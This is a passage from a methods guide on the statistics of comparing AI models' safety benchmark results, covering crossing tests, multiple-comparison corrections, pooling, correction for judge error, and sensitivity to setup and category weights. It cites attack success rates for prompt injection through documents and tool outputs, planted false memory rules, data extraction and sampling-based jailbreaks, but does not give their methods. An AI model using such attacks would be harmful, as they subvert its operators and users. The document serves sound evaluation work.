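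*SafeClawBench* provides a real example, in which GLM-5.1 did better than GPT-5.5 on two types of case. The calculation below uses each model's attack success rate on 100 cases of each type and treats the two models' results as separate samples. A positive gap means GLM-5.1 did better.

| Attack type | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.1 | Gap (points) | Standard error | (Gap/standard error)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
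| Malicious user request | 28% | 21% | +7 | 6.1 | 1.33 |
| Instructions in a document or web page | 10% | 15% | −5 | 4.7 | 1.15 |
| Instructions in a tool's output | 1% | 5% | −4 | 2.4 | 2.79 |
| False rules in memory | 45% | 57% | −12 | 7.0 | 2.92 |
| Extracting protected information | 44% | 57% | −13 | 7.0 | 3.44 |
| Ambiguous request | 15% | 10% | +5 | 4.7 | 1.15 |

The positive gaps sum to 1.33 + 1.15 = 2.48, and the negative gaps sum to 10.30, so Q is 2.48. With six subgroups the p-value is about 0.38, so chance could easily have produced GLM-5.1's two leads. The interaction test gives a p-value of about 0.08, a weak sign that the gaps differ in size. Both p-values are approximate, especially because the tool-output type has only six successful attacks across the two models.

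Both models ran on the same cases, so a paired analysis would probably give smaller standard errors. But even if pairing halved the variance (the squared standard error) of every gap, Q would be about 5.0 and the p-value about 0.14.

The remaining claim, that A is better in every category, is the hardest to support. A must pass a one-sided test at the 5% level in each category. The tests need no correction for the number of categories, because every added category makes the claim harder to establish. If A is no better than B in even one category, the chance that A passes all the tests is at most 5%.

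Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest attack success rate on all six attack types, but its lead over GPT-5.5 passes the one-sided test on only four. The exceptions are extraction (41% vs. 44%) and instructions in a tool's output (0% vs. 1%). The results strongly support ranking Opus ahead of GPT-5.5 overall, but do not establish that it resists every type of attack better.

This standard requires large samples. If A truly refuses 90% of prompts and B 85% in each of ten categories, A has only about a 27% chance of passing all ten tests with 683 separate prompts per model in each category. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,160 prompts per model in each category.

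### Failing to find a crossing does not prove agreement

A test on small categories can easily miss a real crossing. Suppose model A leads model B by 90% to 85% in one category and trails by the same margin in another. With 50 separate prompts per model in each category, the Gail-Simon test detects this crossing at the 5% level only about 4% of the time, compared with about 77% of the time with 683 prompts.

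*Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes this test, and the range test that researchers often use for the same purpose, as "not very powerful". For example, Gail and Simon analysed data on 1,260 patients with breast cancer, in four subgroups defined by age and hormone-receptor level. Among younger patients with low receptor levels, 60% of those who received tamoxifen with two other drugs were alive and free of disease after three years, compared with 44% of those who received only the other two drugs. In the other three subgroups, patients who received tamoxifen did worse. Q is 4.28 and the p-value is 0.088, so the crossing is not significant at the 5% level.

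Heller and Solari (2023), in *Simultaneous directional inference*, applied a newer method to the same data. They concluded with 95% confidence that adding tamoxifen helped in at least one subgroup and did not help in at least one other. It would therefore have been a mistake to read the earlier p-value as proof that the subgroups agreed.

Comparing which categories reach significance is no better. Model A might have a significant lead on fraud but not on self-harm only because the fraud category is larger. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* warns against this kind of comparison in cancer research and recommends confidence intervals and a direct test of the interaction instead.

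To show that two models perform about equally in a category, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. The evaluator decides in advance how large a gap would matter, say 5 points, and claims equivalence only if the confidence interval for the gap lies within 5 points of zero. Suppose A refuses 44 of 50 fraud prompts and B refuses 43 of 50 different fraud prompts. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −11 to +15 points, so either model could be well ahead.

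### Correct for searching many categories

If two models are identical and an evaluator tests ten categories at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one category shows a significant difference. Comparing more models makes false positives more likely. Five models form ten pairs, so comparing every pair on six attack types means 60 tests, about three of which would be significant by chance if all the models were identical.

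The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method also limits the chance of making any false claim to 5%, but can detect more real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 10 tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method allows some false claims but limits their expected share of all claims to 5%. It finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is no more than i × 0.05/10, and counts the differences with the i smallest p-values as real.

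Suppose the five smallest of ten p-values are 0.002, 0.0055, 0.009, 0.018 and 0.04, and the other five are above 0.1. Five results are significant without correction, one with Bonferroni, two with Holm and four with Benjamini-Hochberg. Holm's method is usually better for a published claim that a model is unsafe in a particular category. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for categories to test again, because a false lead only means running some extra prompts.

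A significant difference between two models doesn't establish which one is better. Heller and Solari note that when the tests are independent and meet a standard technical condition, Holm's method also limits the chance of naming the wrong model as better. Tests on categories that share no prompts are close to independent.

Correcting for multiple comparisons requires even larger samples. For the 40 leaderboard pairs that Kotawala examined, the Bonferroni correction roughly doubled the number of questions needed and raised the number of unresolved pairs from 11 to 14. An evaluator can limit this increase by naming a few important categories before the test and treating the rest as exploratory. None of these methods can correct for categories that the evaluator invented after seeing the results, because no one can count how many others might have been tried.

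### Borrow information across categories

Hierarchical models offer a compromise between trusting each small category and ignoring categories altogether. They estimate all the gaps together and pull each one towards the average, with the noisiest moving the most. This is called partial pooling. In its simplest form,

estimated gap = average gap + λ × (observed gap − average gap), where λ = τ²/(τ² + s²).

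Here s is the standard error of the category's gap, and τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps between categories.

Suppose A leads by 3 points on average, the true gaps vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, and B has an observed lead of 6 points in one category. With 50 prompts per model, s is about 6.8 points, as in the first example, so λ is 0.16 and A's estimated lead in that category is about 1.5 points. With 500 prompts per model, λ rises to 0.66 and B's estimated lead is about 2.9 points, so the same observed gap is now credible evidence of a crossing.

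Partial pooling assumes that, before seeing the data, the evaluator has no reason to expect an unusual gap in any particular category. That assumption is doubtful if one developer trained its model specifically to refuse requests about biological weapons. Pooling could then hide a real weakness, so the evaluator should also report the unpooled rates. τ is also hard to estimate when there are only a few categories.

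In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3) by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The report distinguishes two quantities that a single score can represent. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions that could have been in it.

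The choice between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy affects how much uncertainty to report. Benchmark accuracy covers only the exact questions in the test, so there is no data noise, and repeated trials can make the estimate as precise as the evaluator likes. Generalized accuracy has wider intervals because it treats those questions as a sample from a larger set. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A safety evaluator usually wants to know about requests that are not in the test, so generalized accuracy is normally the right target.

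Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They estimated each language model's ability with generalized linear mixed models, which treat question difficulties as draws from a common distribution. The Rasch model becomes a simple mixed model if we treat its prompt difficulties the same way. For generalized accuracy, the mixed models gave similar estimates to ordinary averages, but with narrower intervals.

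Mixed models can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on reading tables and one on judging logical arguments. On the table task, performance varied more from question to question, but answers to any one question were more consistent. A safety evaluator could use the same analysis to distinguish a category where a model always fails on a few prompts from one where it occasionally fails on all of them. Repeating an attack would greatly increase its chance of success in the second case but barely change it in the first.

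The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check. The three benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so the gain in precision may differ for refusals. To compare models by harm category, the evaluator would have to add a term for how much each model's performance in each category differs from its usual level. Partial pooling would then apply to those terms.

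### How many deletions would change the ranking

Another way to examine a close ranking is to count how many results someone would have to remove to change it. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi did this in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) for leaderboards based on votes, where a person or an AI judge picks the better of two models' answers. They searched for the votes that most influenced the ranking, removed them and recalculated the scores.

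One leaderboard had 57,477 votes on 64 models. Deleting five chosen votes, or about 0.01%, changed which model ranked first, and deleting two changed which models made the top 22. A stricter standard counted a change in the top 22 only if the model in 23rd place overtook the one in 22nd by enough that their 95% confidence intervals no longer overlapped, which took 19 deletions. On a leaderboard for web development, changing the top 12 took three deletions by the ordinary standard and 342 by the stricter one. Averaged over all the tests, which also included adding and reversing votes, the stricter standard required about 13 times as many changes to the votes.

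These results concern preferences rather than safety, and the researchers chose the most damaging deletions they could find. Random changes barely affected the overall ranking. The figures therefore matter most for manipulation and for models that are nearly tied.

For refusal rates on shared prompts, the deletion count takes only simple arithmetic. In the paired example above, 12 prompts were refused only by A and 2 only by B. Deleting 11 of those 12, or 5.5% of the 200 prompts, would give B the higher refusal rate.

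A lead can be real even if deleting a small percentage of prompts would reverse it. Suppose two models answer the same 20,000 prompts, and only A refuses 550 of them while only B refuses 450. Deleting 101 of the prompts that only A refused, about 0.5% of the total, would reverse the order. But McNemar's statistic is 100/√1,000 ≈ 3.2 (p ≈ 0.002), so A's half-point lead is very unlikely to be noise.

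## Test whether the judge or the test setup changes the order

More prompts reduce sampling noise, but they do not correct for a judge that mislabels one model's responses more often than another's. A statistically significant lead can still come from the judge or from the test setup (the prompt template, sampling settings, scoring rule and software around the model).

### How labelling errors change the order

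Suppose the score is the refusal rate on harmful prompts. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals. Its specificity is the share of other responses that it correctly labels as something else. If a model's true refusal rate is r, the evaluator will on average observe

observed rate = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity).

The first term counts the refusals that the judge recognises, and the second counts the other responses that it mistakes for refusals.

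If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on two models, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

observed gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The factor in brackets is Youden's J, applied here to the judge instead of the model. When sensitivity and specificity add up to more than one, J is positive, so the models keep their true order and only the gap between them narrows. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, a true lead of 4 points shrinks to 3.4 points.

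Unequal errors can reverse the order, as in this constructed case:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True refusal rate | 80% | 76% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 98% |
| Judge's specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Observed refusal rate | 73% | 75.7% |

Model A refuses more often, but B appears to lead by 2.7 points because the judge misses more of A's refusals. This might happen if A refuses politely and at length while B uses a stock phrase. If B's figures stay the same, the measured order reverses once the judge's sensitivity on A drops below about 93%.

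A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still distort the comparison between them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each system and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the observed attack success rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed attacks on the first system as successes, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. The paper also cites a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models.

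A judge that treats two models alike can still change their aggregate order if it is less reliable in some subgroups than in others and each model leads in at least one. Suppose A refuses 90% of overt and 60% of disguised requests, while B refuses 80% and 68%. With equal weights, A leads by 75% to 74%. If the judge's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is 0.6 on overt requests and 0.95 on disguised ones, A's 10-point lead on overt requests shrinks to 6 points and B's 8-point lead on disguised ones shrinks to 7.6, so B comes out ahead by 0.8 points in the aggregate. The judge's errors reduce the effective weight of overt requests. They could not reverse the order if A led in both subgroups.

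### Check the judge against human labels

To find out whether any of this has happened, the evaluator needs human labels on a random sample of responses from every model and every subgroup. The labellers should use the judge's definition of a correct response, but should not see which model wrote a response or how the judge labelled it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of product recommendations rather than safety, acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which makes people more likely to agree with it.

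For each model, the evaluator then estimates the judge's sensitivity from the responses people labelled as refusals and its specificity from the rest. Small samples give rough estimates. If the judge recognises 18 of 20 refusals, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is about 70% to 97%. Specificity is even harder to estimate for a model that refuses 95% of prompts, because 100 labelled responses will include only about five that are not refusals. The evaluator can label extra responses from the rarer group, but must then weight each response by how many it represents.

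With error rates in hand, the evaluator can solve the formula for the true rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. In the constructed example, the estimator gives 0.68/0.85 = 80% for A and 0.707/0.93 = 76% for B, which restores the true order.

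Those answers are exact only because the example gives the exact error rates. In practice, the evaluator also has to allow for uncertainty in the human labels. The simplest way is to extend the clustered bootstrap. Each time the evaluator redraws the prompts, they also redraw the human-labelled responses separately for each model, then recalculate the error rates and the corrected gap.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a similar procedure for reviews of scientific papers. Its judge had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. The study repeats the calculation 10,000 times, redrawing both rates and the papers each time.

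The resulting intervals can be wide. Suppose the observed rates for A and B come from 1,000 prompts each, and the error rates come from human labels on 200 other responses per model. A's corrected lead is 4 points, but if we treat the two models' results as separate samples, the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +11. With human labels on all 1,000 responses per model, it would run from 0.4 to 7.6. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to allocate a limited number of human labels to narrow the interval.

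With very few labels, the correction can give impossible results. In the recommendation audit, one specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it fell below zero. For small subgroups, it is better to report the raw rates and the labelled counts than a corrected rate.

### Estimate the errors separately for each model

Evaluators can save labelling work by applying one estimate of sensitivity and one of specificity to every model, but this cannot fix a wrong order, because the correction subtracts the same number from every observed rate and divides by the same J. If we use the average sensitivity of 94% for both models in the constructed case, the corrected rates are 76.4% for A and 79.4% for B, so B's false lead grows from 2.7 to 3 points.

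*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much larger failure on real data. It compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology part of MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval |
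|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Applying a shared correction to both models made the wrong answer more extreme. Correcting each model separately gave an interval too wide to use, because it meant dividing Gemma's result by a J near zero.

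PPI++ avoids that division. It starts from the rate in a model's human-labelled sample, then adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on the full test and its rate on that sample. The fraction falls towards zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate then depends mostly on the human labels. Here PPI++ gave the right order but overestimated the gap, and its interval did not contain the true value.

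Applying one shared correction for the judge's errors can misrank models even when those errors look similar across models. On the mathematics questions, the difference in J between the two models was not statistically significant, and the models were nearly tied, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead. The shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models.

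### Reword the judge's instructions

Human labels are expensive, but an evaluator can cheaply have an AI judge relabel saved responses under different instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, did this with six models' responses to 400 requests from the HarmBench safety benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every response under 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. The prompts asked for either a claim-by-claim assessment or a single overall judgement, with or without an expert persona for the judge, and each of these four combinations had three wordings.

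DeepSeek V3's harmful response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge prompt. Rewording alone, with the structure and persona unchanged, moved it by up to 20.1 points. The ranking of the models changed much less, because wordings that made the judge stricter tended to raise several models' rates together. The mean Kendall's tau between prompts was 0.89, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. With six models, 0.89 means that the rankings from two prompts typically differ on roughly one of the 15 pairs of models.

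Zhang also resampled the requests 1,000 times and counted how often a pair of models changed order between at least two of the 12 prompts. The table shows the four highest figures alongside the order in the published rates.

| Pair | Resamples with a change of order | Safer model in the published rates |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.6% | Sonnet under 9 prompts, GLM under 2, tied under 1 |
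| Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.9% | Kimi under 11, Sonnet under 1 |
| GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 | 55.8% | GPT under 11, tied under 1 |
| GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 | 51.5% | MiniMax under 11, tied under 1 |

The percentages make the ranking look less stable than it is. A near-tie under one of the 12 prompts is enough for a resample to count toward them, and resampling adds its own noise. In the published rates, only two pairs of models change order, and Sonnet leads Kimi under just one prompt, by 0.6 points. DeepSeek is the least safe model under every prompt.

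The harmful rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, far more than in any other category. The rate varied by 5.4 points for misinformation, 4.3 for chemical and biological requests, 3.5 for cybercrime, 3.1 for other illegal activity, 1.6 for general harm and zero for harassment. The average rate across all six models varied by about 12 points. Copyright makes up a quarter of the requests, and these figures imply that it accounts for at least 9 of those points. An evaluator mainly concerned with weapons or cybercrime could therefore remove most of the variation by reporting copyright separately.

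Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which wording is most accurate. The judge was also one of the six models under test. A second experiment divided the prompts among three judge models, and mean tau fell to 0.74. Each prompt went to only one judge, so the effects of judge and wording are hard to separate.

### Use the same definition of success

Even a perfect judge cannot make two rates comparable if they answer different questions. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates:

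- Conceptual coherence: the underlying quantities must be worth comparing. The evaluator should specify what counts as success, which harmful goals the test represents, and what resources and how many attempts the attacker has.
- Measurement validity: the observed rates must measure those quantities accurately. This requires prompts that are really harmful and a judge that does not favour one system.

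Their main example of a failure is a comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation's developers reported a success rate of 89% for their attack and 31% for an older one, GCG. For each harmful request, Generation Exploitation produced eight responses under each of 49 sampling settings and used a scoring program to pick the most promising of the 392, while GCG got one response per request. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time, so the comparison could not show which attack was better.

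The same mistake can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose each attempt at any request has a 5% chance of success against model A and 20% against model B. If an evaluator allows 50 attempts per request against A but takes B's rate from a test that allowed only one, A's attack success rate is 92% and B's is 20%.

Chouldechova and colleagues examine the measurement validity of 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another study. The prompts include questions about how adult websites charge for subscriptions, which a model can answer without harm. Of ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answered all ten would have a high attack success rate without being especially unsafe.

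### Change the test setup

Evaluators also choose settings that few benchmarks fully specify. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, measured how often those choices change the order of two models. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B on five benchmarks, varying four things:

- the prompt template (four versions)
- the sampling method (always the likeliest word, or one of two levels of randomness)
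- the number of worked examples in the prompt (none, three or five)
- the scoring rule (reading the model's written answer, or comparing the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers)

Not every combination is possible. Four benchmarks had 48 usable setups and CrowS-Pairs had 12, which makes 612 combinations of model, benchmark and setup.

For each pair of models, let N₊ be the number of setups in which the first scores higher, N₋ the number in which the second does, and |C| the total number of setups, including ties. The measure of instability is

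min(N₊, N₋)/|C|.

If model A leads in 30 of 48 setups, model B leads in 14 and they tie in 4, then 14 of the 48 setups, or 29%, contradict the more common order. This share is zero when the models never switch order, and it cannot exceed 50%.

The table gives the largest value for any pair and how many of the six possible orders of the three models appeared. The last two columns leave out a step-by-step reasoning template and the more random sampling method, which Li and colleagues considered less standard.

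| Benchmark | Largest share, all setups | Orders, all setups | Largest share, standard setups | Orders, standard setups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 5 | 40.7% | 4 |
| BBQ | 43.8% | 4 | 40.7% | 3 |
| ToxiGen | 35.4% | 5 | 44.4% | 4 |
| XSTest | 29.2% | 6 | 33.3% | 5 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25.0% | 3 | 0% | 2 |

On XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, an evaluator could get any order of the three models by choosing the setup. One of the six possible orders appears only with the more random sampling. On CrowS-Pairs, no model overtakes another in the standard setups, so the second order comes from a tie.

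Part of the instability comes from mixing two kinds of measurement. On TruthfulQA, the order was the same in all 12 setups that compared answer probabilities. Among the 36 setups that scored written answers, the most common order appeared 36% of the time. The answer a model rates most probable on a fixed list may not match what it writes, so an evaluator should choose the scoring rule that fits the intended use before looking for instability in the other settings.

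The measure also counts a lead of one question as much as a lead of 100. Because each benchmark had fewer than 300 questions, models of similar ability will often change order. Li and colleagues chose the setups by hand and do not claim that the mix represents common practice. All three models were small and compressed, and the benchmarks did not include jailbreaks or agents. The results therefore show that setup can determine the order of similar small models, but not how often it does so for leading ones.

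Nominally identical setups can give different scores in different software. Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B through three popular evaluation packages, and its scores varied by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. Each package sampled its own questions, and the packages scored different things, such as full answers or answer letters. It is therefore unsafe to compare two models' published scores if they come from different packages, even if both reports name the same benchmark.

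### Benchmark, model and scaffold

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested larger models and wrote down its main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. It covers six models and four benchmarks: BBQ for social bias, TruthfulQA for truthfulness, a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and a set of prompts that models should either answer or refuse. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds (agent harnesses). One let the model use simple tools, one added a critic, and one, called map-reduce, split each question into parts and combined the answers.

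Across 60,112 scored responses, the benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in whether a response was safe, the model 1.5%, and the scaffold 0.5%. Most of the rest was variation between individual responses.

The 1.9% for the interaction between model and benchmark matters more for the ranking than the 15.1%, because a benchmark that is equally hard for every model does not on its own change their order. The interaction measures how much the gaps between models change from one benchmark to another. It is slightly larger than the 1.5% for lasting differences between models, so the order probably depends on which benchmarks the evaluator includes.

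Gringras also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably an average over these benchmarks and scaffolds would separate the models. The estimate was 0.25, but with only five models, its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to support a single safety score or rule one out.

Scaffolds can also change the order, even when the average hardly moves. The table gives the share of responses that resisted sycophancy.

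| Model | Direct | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% |

Opus drops from first to third while the overall rate rises by 0.4 points. Its 6.5-point lead over GPT-5.2 becomes a deficit of 13.6 points, which is too large to be sampling noise. Someone who plans to use a model inside a map-reduce system should therefore test it there.

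On other benchmarks, much of the drop in scores under map-reduce occurred because the scaffold usually failed to pass the multiple-choice options to the calls that worked on parts of a question. When Gringras restored the options on 200 questions about bias and truthfulness, four of the five models tested recovered 40% to 91% of their losses, and Llama 4 recovered none.

Answer format also seemed to change the order. On 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 beat Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% on multiple choice, but Opus won by 75.0% to 60.0% when the models wrote their own answers. The two formats used different scoring methods, so the judge could explain part of the reversal. The choice of questions may matter too, because Opus led on the main study's 500 multiple-choice questions.

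The study's overall rates also give a misleading comparison between Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 89.6% with direct questions, and Opus, which scores 85.2%. Gemini's rate leaves out sycophancy, the hardest benchmark, because an older Gemini model had answered those questions and Gringras excluded its responses. On the three benchmarks the models share, Opus scores about 94%, calculated from the published rates, which puts it ahead of Gemini. An earlier summary of *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) included the older model's responses and attributed 8.1% of the variation to model identity instead of 1.5%.

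Opus may have an advantage because Gringras used it to build most of the testing software. Removing Opus did not change the main finding about map-reduce, but Opus's own rank could still be biased.

Scoring software caused some of the largest false differences. On the prompts that models should answer or refuse, a program that searched for refusal phrases often gave different results from the AI judge, and using it would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. In a separate test of agent software, a program that searched for answer letters counted the word "I" as an answer. This produced a 48-point gap between two products, which fell to 15 points after Gringras fixed the error. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras recalls that the false scores looked normal. Gringras found the error only when reading the responses beside their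 scores.

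## Choose weights and report the result when categories disagree

When each of two models scores better than the other in some categories, and the differences are too large to be noise, testing more prompts will not remove the disagreement. Someone has to decide how much each category counts.

### Find the weight at which the order changes

Suppose model A leads model B by d₁ points in one category and trails by d₂ points in the only other one. If the first category has weight w, A's aggregate lead is

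w × d₁ − (1 − w) × d₂,

which is positive when w is greater than d₂/(d₁ + d₂). For example, if A leads by 12 points on fraud and trails by 4 on self-harm, A ranks first whenever fraud gets more than 4/16, or 25%, of the weight.

The same algebra explains how an average can rise while a model gets worse in one context. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, researchers trained three models to show less gender bias. Average accuracy rose for most kinds of bias, but accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell in all three models. The context gives the answer to clear questions but not to ambiguous ones, where the right answer is that nobody can tell.

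This is a crossing, not a strict reversal. Half the questions were ambiguous, and each model answered the same questions before and after training. Its average could therefore rise only if it gained more accuracy on the clear questions than it lost on the ambiguous ones. Whether the trained model is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A wrong answer to an ambiguous question singles out a person without evidence. Suppose accuracy fell by 6 points on the ambiguous questions and rose by 10 on the clear ones. Anyone who gives ambiguous questions more than 62.5% of the weight would then rate the trained model as worse.

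### Measure how far the weights must move

With more than two categories, there is no single threshold because the evaluator can change the weights in many ways. The flip distance summarizes these possible changes as the smallest share of weight that must move between categories to make the two models' aggregate scores equal.

Let dₖ be A's lead in category k, with a negative number where A trails, and suppose A leads overall. Moving a share t of the weight from A's best category to its worst lowers A's aggregate lead by t × (largest gap − smallest gap). No other move of the same size lowers it more, so

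flip distance = aggregate gap / (largest gap − smallest gap).

Suppose A's gaps over B are +10, +6, +2 and −6 points and each category has a quarter of the weight. The aggregate gap is 3 points and the range is 16, so the flip distance is 3/16 = 0.1875. Moving 18.75 percentage points of weight from the first category to the last gives weights of 6.25%, 25%, 25% and 43.75%. The models tie at those weights, and moving any more weight puts B ahead.

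The formula works only if A's best category has at least that much weight. The comparison of GPT-5.5 with GLM-5.1 on *SafeClawBench* fails this condition. GPT-5.5's attack success rate is 3.7 points lower overall, but the difference ranges from 13 points lower on extracting protected information to 7 points higher on malicious user requests. The formula gives 18.3%, but extraction has only a sixth of the weight, or 16.7%. The evaluator would have to move all of that to malicious user requests, then another 1.8% from GPT-5.5's next-best category, planting false rules in memory. The flip distance is therefore 18.4%, and malicious requests would end up with 35% of the weight.

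This step-by-step method always works if the weights only have to be nonnegative and add up to 1. When there are other restrictions, a linear programme can find the answer. The evaluator looks for new weights vₖ that minimize

½ Σₖ |vₖ − wₖ|

while keeping Σₖ vₖ = 1, every vₖ within its permitted limits, and Σₖ vₖdₖ no greater than zero. The ½ is there because each share that moves appears twice in the sum, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. If no permitted weights satisfy these conditions, A stays ahead under all of them.

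In the four-category example, suppose everyone agrees that each category should get 15% to 40% of the weight. The permitted weights that favour B most are 15%, 15%, 30% and 40%. Even with these, A leads by 1.5 + 0.9 + 0.6 − 2.4 = 0.6 points, so the disagreement about weights does not affect the ranking.

The flip distance does not account for sampling noise. Small categories tend to produce extreme gaps by chance, which widens the range of gaps and makes a ranking look more sensitive to the weights than it is. Partially pooling the gaps reduces this problem.

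### What speaks for each way of combining categories

In this constructed test, the choice of method determines which of three models ranks first. The figures are refusal rates on harmful prompts.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud (700 prompts) | 96% | 88% | 84% |
| Self-harm (200 prompts) | 80% | 92% | 84% |
| Weapons (100 prompts) | 70% | 78% | 84% |
| Weighted by prompt count | **90.2%** | 87.8% | 84% |
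| Weighted equally | 82% | **86%** | 84% |
| Weighted by severity (20%, 20%, 60%) | 77.2% | 82.8% | **84%** |
| Worst category | 70% | 78% | **84%** |

With weights based on prompt count, the flip distance between A and B is 12%. Switching to equal weights moves 37% of the weight, which is more than enough to change their order. If the flip distance had been larger than 37%, both sets of weights would have ranked the two models the same way.

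Weighting categories by prompt count means dividing all correct responses by all prompts. This is simple and uses the data well, because it gives the most weight to large categories, which have the most reliable rates. But the number of prompts in a category may reflect how hard they were to write. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents that use external tools on 245 attacks in five domains. Four domains have 53 to 56 cases each, while browser automation has 30 because its tasks were harder to build.

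The attacks also differ in where they enter the system. About 75% come through the servers that provide the tools, 12% through the host software that runs the agent, and 13% through the user. Zong and colleagues defend this emphasis on servers as reflecting real threats. With these proportions, one point on server attacks counts as much as six points on host attacks, although host attacks succeeded most often. Weighting the three sources equally would remove that imbalance but make the score less precise. If responses vary equally in each group, the standard error of a model's score would rise by about 38%, as if the test had about 128 cases.

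**Equal weights** suit an evaluator who has no reason to think one category matters more than another. But they depend on how the categories are divided. Splitting fraud into phishing and investment scams would double its weight relative to each other category, even with the same prompts.

Categories that look different can also overlap. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined a leaderboard that averages six tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so a third of the weight goes to nearly the same signal. That may be a reason to merge them on a capability leaderboard, but it is a weaker reason in a safety test, because two harms can both deserve weight even if the same models are bad at preventing them.

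An evaluator choosing a model for a particular service can weight each category by expected use, meaning how often the service's users send such requests. This is the best way to predict how many harmful answers the service will give, but the shares must come from similar users. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and related AI topics, and the model rankings varied between types of prompt. More than 1,000 prompts were only greetings, yet voters picked a winner in 79% of them. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose prompt types and weights and see how the ranking changes. A hospital could use the same approach with its own requests.

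Weighting categories by how often people ask about them gives almost no weight to rare disasters. Severity weighting corrects this by multiplying each category's frequency by the harm of one bad answer, but the result depends heavily on the estimate of harm. Suppose requests about fraud are 1,000 times as common as requests about weapons. If a harmful answer about weapons is 100 times as bad as one about fraud, weapons get 9% of the weight. If it is 10,000 times as bad, they get 91%. Experts could easily disagree by that much, so a severity-weighted ranking should be calculated with a range of estimates.

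### How much reweighting changes published rankings

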